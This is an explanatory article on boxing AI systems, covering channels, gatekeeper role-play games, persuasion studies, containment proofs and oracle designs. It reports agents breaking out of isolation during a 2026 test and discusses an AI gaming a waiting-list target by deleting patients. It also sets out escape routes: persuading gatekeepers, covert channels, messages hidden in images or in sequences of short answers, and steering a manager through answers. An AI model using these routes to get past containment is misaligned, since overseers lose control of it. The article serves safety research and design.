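# Boxed AI: what limits on an AI's actions do to its safety, its usefulness and its speed of progress

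## What is a boxed AI, and what does the box restrict?

A boxed AI, or confined AI, is an AI system that can affect the world only through a few channels chosen by its developers or users. A channel is any route by which information or influence passes between the system and everything outside it, such as a text window, an internet connection, a robot arm or a login to a payroll system. The box can be physical, such as a locked room containing a computer with no network cable. More often it is software, usually a sandbox (a computing environment where a program can run without reaching other systems) together with a list of what the program may do.

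Researchers took up the idea as a safeguard against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. People who cannot predict what a very capable system will try to do can still limit what it can access. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore's reference entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, describes the standard setup as a powerful AI cut off from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. That person, the gatekeeper, reads the AI's output and decides what leaves the box. In role-playing experiments, some people playing the AI have persuaded the gatekeeper to let them out.

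The restrictions on a boxed AI come in degrees, and one system can have very little freedom in one respect and a great deal in another.

### Five things a box can limit

1. What the system can observe. It might see one spreadsheet, every live record in a building, or the whole web.
2. Which kinds of action it may take. Displaying text is one kind; running code, sending email and moving money are others.
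3. How many actions it may take in a given time.
4. How much information each action carries. This is the channel's bandwidth, which engineers count in bits.
5. Whether a person must approve an action before it happens. Approval gives somebody the chance to refuse, and it adds latency, the delay between the system choosing an action and the action taking effect.

A system's action economy consists of the kinds of action it may take, the number of actions, the information in each and the need for approval. The phrase comes from tabletop role-playing games, where it refers to the number of actions each character receives, according to the hobby wiki RPG Museum. The games site Black Citadel RPG says it is not an official rule of Dungeons & Dragons, but players use it because the side that takes more actions per round usually wins. A single strong monster can lose to a party of weaker adventurers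 who get more turns. Likewise, what an AI system can accomplish depends on how often and in what ways it may act, as well as on how clever it is.

Unlike a turn in a game, which is a fairly standard unit, one action by an AI might be a single word or a complete computer program, so bandwidth needs its own limit. A message picked from N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong considered a system that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which comes to about 1.6 bits. Letting it give a probability to three figures raises that to roughly ten bits. Armstrong reasoned that a system with so few bits per answer would need much longer to persuade anyone to do anything. He also saw that the number of answers matters as much as their size, since each one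 is another chance to pass a hidden message.

The total information a boxed AI can send out is the number of answers it may give multiplied by the information each can carry. Twenty yes-or-no answers a day carry twenty bits. A one-page memo of 3,000 characters, even at a modest one bit per character, carries as much information as 150 days of those answers.

Observation is separate from action because it concerns the information that flows into a system, but the two sometimes overlap. To look something up on the web, a system has to send a request to someone's server, and that request is a small action that contains words.

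### One hospital, four boxes

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to cut the time that patients wait for a hip operation, and loosens the box in four stages.

| Stage | What it observes | Kinds of action | Number | Information in each | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Last year's appointments, names removed | Answering a question | 20 a day | 1 bit | People carry out everything |
| Written advice | The same, plus staff rotas | Writing a memo | 1 a day | Thousands of bits | People carry out everything |
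| Approved actions | Current bookings | Proposing changes to bookings | As many as managers can review | One booking change | A manager, every time |
| Free use | All the hospital's live systems | Booking, messaging, staffing, ordering | No set limit | No set limit | None |

At the first stage, the managers ask whether a Saturday clinic would shorten the typical wait by more than a week, and the AI replies yes. That answer may well be useful, but the managers had to think of the Saturday clinic themselves. If the main cause of the delay is that patients wait for a scan before they see a surgeon, the managers won't learn this from the AI until someone asks about the scanner.

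If the AI can write one memo a day, it can bring up the scanner without being asked and propose a new timetable. It can also try to persuade the manager, or hide a bad assumption where it is easy to miss. Only a manager can change anything in the hospital, but reading the memo already affects the manager, and nobody has to approve the memo before then.

At the third stage, the AI drafts changes to the booking system, and each takes effect only when a manager accepts it. A manager who spends three minutes on each proposal can review 160 in an eight-hour day. If the AI can draft 5,000 in that time, the manager's reviewing speed limits how many take effect. Delay can also make a proposal useless. If a patient cancels a 9:30 appointment at 9:00, the AI can propose giving the slot to someone else, but the slot will have passed if the manager approves the change at 10:00.

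Free use solves that problem, because the AI fills the half-past-nine slot within seconds, texts the replacement patient and moves a nurse to cover. But it could also lower the average wait by removing the longest-waiting patients from the list, and nobody would be there to stop it.

Each step in the table changes several settings at once, as real deployments tend to. If a hospital found the last arrangement ten times as useful as the first, it would not know whether the gain came from richer data, a wider choice of actions, a larger number of actions or the lack of an approval requirement. Any comparison between "boxed" and "unboxed" systems has the same problem if it does not report which settings changed.

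### Oracles, tools and agents

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, like the hospital's system while it gives yes-or-no replies. A tool AI works out and displays options, and people choose which to carry out. An agent carries out sequences of actions itself to complete a task.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

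A tool and an oracle can look identical from outside, since both may only put text on a screen. As part of a larger case for building tools, Karnofsky complained that people who wrote about oracles had in mind an agent trapped in a box, with aims of its own that its answers might serve. He argued that a tool has no such aims and so no reason to trick anyone. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* for a reading group, an oracle may be either a tool without goals or a goal-directed agent whose only permitted action is answering. The word "oracle" therefore describes a system's output, while Karnofsky's "tool" is partly a claim that the system has no aims of its own, which the hospital manager reading a memo can't check directly.

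Bostrom further divided agents into genies, which carry out one command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range objectives on their own. Either might preview its actions before taking them. In the hospital's approved-actions stage, the AI is in effect a genie that must preview its actions. Grace points out that, despite the grand name, an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would still count as a sovereign.

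### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it aims at

All five restrictions limit a system's abilities. The other broad way to make an AI safe is to shape its aims, by training or designing it so that it does not try to do harm. Bostrom called these two approaches capability control and motivation selection. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for IEET, a technology think tank, lists boxing as one of four kinds of capability control. The others are giving the system incentives to behave, stunting it (holding back its intelligence or knowledge) and setting tripwires that detect dangerous behaviour. Armstrong similarly defined boxing as steps to "restrict its means of influencing the world".

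The example of patients being deleted from the waiting list shows how the approaches differ. A hospital can deny the AI permission to delete entries, but the AI could still advise a manager to delete them, perhaps in a memo arguing that old records should be cleared out. An AI that aimed to get people treated, rather than to lower the number waiting, would have no reason to shorten the list this way, whatever its permissions. But aims are harder to install and inspect than permissions.

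Armstrong thought that boxing an AI could make its aims easier to specify. Groups with very different politics would each want to build their own values into an AI that acted freely, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Describing that takes far less than describing a whole ethics. The argument is attractive for narrow factual questions but weakens as the questions get broader. An oracle writing a memo on how to run a hospital, for example, has to decide whose waiting matters most, and accuracy does not settle that.

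### From confined programs to personal agents

The problem is older than the worry about superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 1973, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson started by giving the program access only to what it needs, which security engineers now call least privilege, and then listed the leaks that remain. The program might leave a file where its owner can find it, encode a few bits of the data in the bill, or vary its speed so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern from the system's performance. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which were not built to carry information, covert channels.

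A program that calls no other program cannot leak a customer's data, but Lampson judged total isolation "quite impractical", since almost any useful program needs services from the system it runs on. His alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program sends out through the bill or the system load, even if that slowed the program down. A less demanding option, for a customer willing to accept some leakage, was to cap how many bits the covert channels could carry. Lampson also warned that a program that works unconfined might not work under confinement, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness existed before anyone applied the idea to AI.

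Twenty years after Lampson described a customer who feared losing secrets, people worried about what a confined program might do to those outside. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of superhuman machines safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have ten years to prepare each piece of "helpful advice" while about five minutes passed outside. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a clearly weaker machine, and that competition would favour more dangerous machines. Both arguments rest on imagined machines, because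 Vinge had no system to test them on.

Two papers from 2012 turned these exchanges into a research topic. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to make a box "leakproof". He defined an "AI confinement problem", echoing Lampson, and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from its work. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy proposed the more modest use of a box as a place to test a human-level AI before use, because testing such a system might itself be unsafe.

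Most of this work assumed that advanced AI would start in a box and that the hard decision would be whether to let it out, but commercial AI developed differently. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, and by December it was offering them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) describes them as able to work "without any supervision or assistance". Some limits remain. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and what it can do depends on which accounts and services its user connects. But the user choosing those connections is a customer who wants errands done, and every account they add makes the agent more useful and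 less restricted.

Whether that customer, or the hospital, has chosen well depends on three questions that arguments about boxing often mix up. Does the box restrict the system to affecting the world only through the channels somebody chose? How much useful work does the box prevent? And how fast does the system improve if it can learn only from what the box lets in and try only what the box lets out? An answer to one is weak evidence about the others. A gatekeeper giving in to a clever argument doesn't show how many weeks of waiting the hospital could save with yes-or-no answers. A confined system being useful on its first day doesn't show that it could have become capable in confinement, because its developers may have trained it on much of the internet before confining it.

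## Can a box hold a capable system?

A box can fail technically, if the AI uses a route that its builders overlooked or secured badly. It can also fail through its people, if someone with the power to widen a channel or open the box does so when they shouldn't.

A box can fail in ordinary technical ways, because a channel often carries more than its builders intended. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of an AI that is allowed to output only images. The AI might hide messages in the images or attack a computer by exploiting a flaw in the software that processes them.

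In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is evidence about the boxes companies actually build, but a more careful design might have contained the same agents.

Many people who reject boxing make the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable AI would escape even the best box anyone could build. The best-known support for this claim comes from a few role-playing games and a mathematical proof.

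### The gatekeeper games

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started the games in 2002 to settle an argument. People kept telling him that an AI in sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers, could never get out, because the programmers could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky thought an AI smarter than any human would make them want to release it. He offered to play the AI himself, in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

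Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean played in July for $20 and also let him out. Yudkowsky then wrote down a fuller set of rules for future games:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. Tricking someone into typing the right words does not count.
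- The AI player may promise the character anything, but may not bribe or threaten the real person.
- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one, and a gatekeeper who wants a week to think finds that the week has passed by the next message.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky then played three more games for much larger sums. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recalled that people had begun offering stakes such as $5,000. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped playing. Across all five games, he was let out three times.

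Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games. He set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Bloom and Multicore report that both men got out on "many - but not all" occasions. Their entry gives no separate count for Corwin.

These results show that some people who felt sure of themselves gave in to a human typing messages, but they are weak evidence of how often that would happen. With three releases in five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the release rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The games also provide little evidence that higher stakes made gatekeepers less likely to give in. Both gatekeepers playing for small sums gave in and two of the three playing for thousands did not, but if the stakes made no difference, three releases spread at random over five games would still include both small-stakes games 30%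 of the time.

The players were also unusual. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people might be harder to persuade than the average engineer, or easier if they had never thought through the best arguments against them. He relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him curious rather than convinced.

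The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted it so that onlookers could not read a transcript and claim that they would have resisted. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on someone guarding a real machine, or to something that made sense only in a game. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

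Other people have since played the game, some as the AI and some as the gatekeeper. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites replications of Yudkowsky's result. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, a person who played the AI describes losing to the gatekeeper despite an elaborate bluff about a computer program.

A more basic objection is that the game may not resemble confinement at all. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* imagines Yudkowsky in a real jail and doubts that he could talk his way out in a few hours. That seems right, partly because a jailer who wants to free a prisoner usually lacks the authority and has colleagues who would notice. The game removes those obstacles by giving one gatekeeper both the power and the right to open the box. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, or a gatekeeper who could release the AI but wasn't authorized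 to, and left those tests for others to run.

In one respect, the comparison also makes the box look more secure than it would be. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew they were talking to a man who could not really cure cancer. Someone guarding a real superintelligence would have more to fear from releasing it, but might also have more to gain.

### Measuring persuasion

Much larger experiments have now tested AI persuasion, although none involves a locked box. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

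The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

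The most useful result for boxing comes from a condition in which the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had returned for another eight hours of coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. In boxing terms, cutting the channel's bandwidth by about four-fifths and adding a minute and a half of latency made the AI less persuasive. Armstrong had predicted something similar for an oracle that could send only a few bits per answer.

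The slower AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, so a gatekeeper can't rely on noticing when the AI is making things up.

People who talked to an AI in these experiments had no duty to resist it, and changing someone's view of a policy is very different from persuading an engineer to break a safety rule. The systems tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also weaker than the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, so the tie at human speed doesn't show how a stronger model would do.

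The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This does not help if the gatekeeper can open the box during the conversation. It might help if the rules require a long wait between hearing an argument and acting on it, but the study did not measure how much of the effect wears off in the first days.

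### A proof about arbitrary programs

A developer who distrusts gatekeepers might replace them with software that inspects each program before it runs and blocks the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such software can be right about every program.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

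Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm detector would solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist either. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that always says correctly whether running program R on data D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, which is harmless in itself, and then does something harmful.
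3. If T finishes, HaltHarm reaches its second instruction and harms people. If T runs forever, it never gets there.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) therefore returns "true" exactly when T finishes on I. That answers Turing's question for every T and I, which is impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version, in which a hypothetical AI contains a copy of the safety checker. The AI runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicted.

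Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and that its input is the state of the whole world. A checker for that machine would then have to work for every program.

The theorem rules out perfect sorting of harmful programs from harmless ones. The paper defines a machine as "containable" only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. A checker that blocks everything, or blocks whatever it can't prove harmless, is still possible and easy to write, but it will stop some programs that would have done good. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. Because a checker that never lets harm through must sometimes block harmless work, the theorem matters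 as much for a boxed system's usefulness as for its safety.

### Checking one program instead of all of them

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge observed that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely establish facts about specific pieces of software, and they could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, also wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

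Alfonseca and colleagues discussed "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, but particular cases can still be solved. In 2021 the case of programs with five internal states was open, because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it by working through the remaining programs.

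Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They argued that anyone who wants a superintelligence wants it to help with global problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that existing formal verification methods work for tasks like scheduling trains but not for a system whose input is the world. The CSER researchers answered that even these global problems are not arbitrary, and that a machine that ran programs at random would hardly count as intelligent. But they conceded that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice, even if it can be predicted in principle.

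The paper by Melo and colleagues, who looked for systems whose safety can be decided, shows how wide the gap is between what can be checked in principle and what can be checked in practice. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all and compare each output with a formal definition of acceptable behaviour. But a 40-character question, at eight bits per character, has 2^320 possible forms, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

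Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a "judge" program to check each answer as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Every answer that leaves the system then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to understand the network. The hard part becomes writing the judge. In the hospital example, a judge could easily enforce a rule such as "never delete a patient from the list", but a rule against giving advice that leaves patients worse off would be much harder to write as a program.

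The guarantee can also disappear when a developer turns the network into an agent by running it in a loop where each output helps determine the next input. The loop may never end even though every step does, and a judge that approved each step has not necessarily approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Besides slowing an AI down, a limit on the number of actions therefore makes it possible in principle to check what the AI will do.

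Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks this helps too little. He agrees that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though often only with an impractical amount of computing. But he proves that when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell from the current version's safety whether the next version will be safe. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need its own supervisor.

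That is a serious problem for any plan to certify an AI once and then let it improve itself freely. It matters less if the box forbids the AI to change its own code, because the developers can examine each new version before they run it. They lose any speed that self-modification might have brought, and the examination may still miss something. No theorem rules out a restricted system that stays in its box, but nobody can yet check a large model thoroughly enough to prove that it will stay there.

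### The security engineers' case

Engineers who protect banks and military networks routinely work without that kind of proof. They assume that a capable attacker will try to get in, and they design defenses that make a successful attack expensive, slow and likely to set off an alarm. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), by Vermeer and Heitzenrater for the think tank RAND, applies this approach to superintelligence. It presents the approach as a hypothesis to be tested and does not claim that perfect containment is possible.

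Vermeer and Heitzenrater start from the premise that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Some calculations take too long on any computer that could exist, no system can extract information from a signal that doesn't contain it, and changing anything in the physical world takes energy and time. They want engineers to build protocols from these limits, add working practices that people can follow, and state exactly which abilities they expect the attacker to have.

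They illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan's assumed abilities grow at each stage, from finding stored encryption keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add protection to match:

- They move the keys to a device with no network connection.
- They shield the equipment so that radio signals can't get in or out.
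- They switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- As a last resort, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that nobody uses again.

The one-time pad is the clearest example of a limit that holds for any mind, however intelligent. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a single bit, 0 or 1, and tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. On heads she sends the bit unchanged, and on tails she sends the opposite. If AIvan intercepts a 1, the original bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Greater intelligence would not help him, because the intercepted signal contains no information about the message.

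Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that people are the weak point here too, but point out that an AI can't count on persuading anyone and risks exposure by trying. They recommend requiring several people to authorise anything important, or splitting a secret between people so that none of them can use it alone. If three keyholders each independently had a 10% chance of giving in, an AI would win over all three in one of every thousand attempts on average. In the other 999, at least one person would refuse and could raise the alarm.

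The alarm matters as much as the low odds of any one attempt succeeding, because an AI that could make a thousand such attempts unnoticed would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the engineers judge independently, but an argument that convinces one engineer may well convince a colleague with the same training. Even so, the proposal directly addresses the weakness that the role-plays exposed. Yudkowsky's rules gave one person sole power over the box, and a real laboratory has no reason to do that.

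The Alice and Bob story also fits boxing less well because AIvan is an eavesdropper whom both of them want to exclude, while the AI in a box is one of the two parties to the conversation. Encryption can stop a boxed AI from reading other people's messages or forging their approval, but it can't protect the gatekeeper from the AI's own words, because the purpose of the box is to let the gatekeeper read them.

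### Known limits and unknown routes

The most direct objection to the RAND hypothesis is that people already defeat safeguards like these. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached industrial computers in Iran that had no internet connection. Shielding a room doesn't stop a person from walking out with a message, and even the best encryption fails once a keyholder gives away the key. Narrow bandwidth doesn't help if a few bits can do the damage. If attackers of ordinary intelligence can get past these safeguards, a superintelligence should find it easier.

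Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these are failures of practice, and that the underlying limits held. During the Second World War, for example, Soviet manufacturers duplicated some pages of their one-time pads, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read part of the traffic. The mathematics of the pad was not at fault. But this gives much less reason to trust boxes than to trust the mathematics, because an attacker needs only one mistake anywhere in the system, and organisations under pressure make many. The July 2026 break-in suggests that AI developers make such mistakes too.

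The speed of AI progress adds to the problem. Engineers have to reassess their safeguards whenever the attacker's abilities change, and a large organisation can take years to replace its equipment. A box designed for this year's model may be used next year, almost unchanged, for a much stronger one.

A boxed AI has handicaps that a human intruder doesn't. Its keepers decide how much computing power it gets, what it may observe, how long it runs and whether it keeps memories between runs. A hacker targeting a bank can study it for months and try again from another address. An AI in a well-designed box may have no way to learn how its containment works, and its keepers can switch it off after one suspicious attempt.

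Whether those handicaps would be enough depends on how much weight to give methods that nobody has thought of. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says a superintelligence would persuade its way out, unless it did "something even more creative than that". Bloom and Multicore list the discovery of unknown physics among the more speculative possibilities. Designers can't test a box against an attack they can't imagine, and a long record of holding weaker systems is poor evidence that the box would hold a much stronger one.

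New physics may be the smallest concern when boxing an AI. The laws of nature limit what an AI can do, but engineers secure a machine according to their own description of it, which always leaves something out. Lampson's confined program could leak data through ordinary computing, by varying its speed, which nobody had thought of as a channel. A superintelligence would presumably find more such routes than its designers had.

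The argument from unforeseen methods is hard to weigh because it applies to every possible safeguard and doesn't quantify the risk for any of them. Taken to its conclusion, it would wrongly count equally against a sealed machine and one connected to the internet. The sealed machine is safer because an AI can't use a channel that engineers have removed, even if they hadn't understood all its dangers. For this reason, *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends tightening the box as the system inside becomes more capable. Past some level of intelligence, it recommends not letting an untrusted AI hold a two-way conversation with anyone, and past a higher one, handling even the AI's log files with great care.

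## If the box holds, are the answers safe to use?

Even if engineers build a box with no overlooked channels and no gatekeeper ever opens it, people will still read what the AI writes and act on some of it, since that is why they built the system. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless. A system that nobody can observe is useless, and once somebody observes it, information has come out and begun to affect people.

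Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn this into an argument against boxing in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete "safe, but useless". To get a new technology out of a superintelligence, somebody has to build what it describes. They imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice. If its designs are beyond any human engineer, Alice will have to carry out steps that she doesn't understand, and the AI will in effect be acting in the world through her.

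The argument does not depend on Alice being gullible. She can refuse every request to open the box and still build the machine.

### What makes a useful answer dangerous

People often follow instructions they don't understand, usually without disaster. Alice's work is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest only if she also can't check the answer and the AI chose it for the effects it will have.

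If Alice asks the AI for the combination to a locked safe, she can check the answer by trying it, even if she doesn't know how the AI worked it out. The AI's motives make no difference to whether the combination is right.

Now suppose Alice asks for a 200-step recipe for a new building material, which she can't check, and the AI simply reports the steps it expects to work. It may be wrong about step 140, and Alice may start a fire. But a random mistake in a long recipe usually produces something that doesn't work, just as a random typo in a program usually makes it crash. The recipe would produce a working weapon only if many steps were wrong in ways that fit together, which is very unlikely unless something selected the errors for that result.

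When Alice can't check the answer and the AI has selected it for its effects, the argument is convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her position to studying a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick her. But they have in mind inventions that no human could produce, and a lot of useful work is more modest. The hospital's managers can understand a proposal to scan patients before they see a surgeon, even if none of them had thought of it. So the dilemma gets worse as people ask for more ambitious work.

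Researchers have tried to remove the AI's reason for choosing answers by their effects, or to limit the effects it can choose between.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give an answer that gets it released.

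The developers could switch the oracle off, with no reward, before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating people, but it would gain nothing by being accurate either. The "counterfactual oracle" solves this with a random event:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that people will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, o.
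3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it does not. The oracle then gets no reward and shuts down, and people read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the device does hide the answer, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value, F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward rule is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it did not. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the true value is equally likely to be 10 or 20, answering 15 loses 25 points every time, while answering 10 loses nothing half the time and 100 points the other half, or 50 on average.

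A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it. But whenever somebody does, I_E is zero and so is the reward, even if the oracle escapes. The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, and then only through its accuracy. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer.

This works only if the oracle cannot influence the random device or tamper with the scoring system. The oracle must also have no aim except earning this reward. That is a large assumption, because training can leave a system with other aims.

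The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If the device hides one answer in 100, collecting 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions. At 20 questions a day, the hospital's system would need 137 years. Hiding half the answers would cut this to less than three years, but the managers would never see that half.

Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one random event, so a developer could ask them in large batches. But each time the device hides an answer, somebody still has to find out the truth, for example by testing whether a treatment works.

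The answer can also become wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the right answer under the scoring rule was 6, but publishing that answer raised the profit to 7.8.

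An oracle rewarded for being right in public would do better to answer 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its forecast would be perfectly accurate and would itself have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about public outcomes, but it has no reason to move the market.

For warnings, people often need a prediction that ignores its own effect. For example, a hospital may want to know how many patients it will turn away in January if it changes nothing in response to the forecast.

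People can still undermine the design if, when the device hides an answer, the managers put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people act on the second oracle's advice.

### Letting an oracle say very little

People can read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle", but it can only choose answers from a short list. For example, a hospital's managers might draw up 32 timetables they would be content to use and ask the AI which would shorten waits the most. Its reply would carry five bits of information. If the AI deliberately names the worst timetable, patients will wait longer than they would under the best one, but the hospital will still have a timetable its managers approved. The AI also can't suggest a better timetable that isn't on the list.

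A short list lets people ask questions that an automatic system couldn't score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funder pays for the project that the oracle names and for another picked at random, and later rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment can be entirely subjective.

The design works badly when naming an outcome helps to bring it about. If investors buy whichever share the oracle names, it can name almost any share and be right.

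Short answers can also combine to carry a longer message. The hospital's AI gives 20 yes-or-no answers a day, which can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences, enough to encode any six-digit passcode. Over 30 days, its 600 answers could encode 75 characters of text.

A boxed AI could steer someone through its answers without hiding a secret code in them. In a game of twenty questions, each reply affects what the player asks next, and 20 yes-or-no replies can pick out one object from about a million. In the same way, an AI could steer a manager towards any of a million plans if she chose each question based on the last answer. Every answer would look harmless, and she would probably think the plan was her own.

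Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle's reward to depend on one answer at a time. An oracle rewarded for a whole series of answers could give a worse answer now to get a higher reward later.

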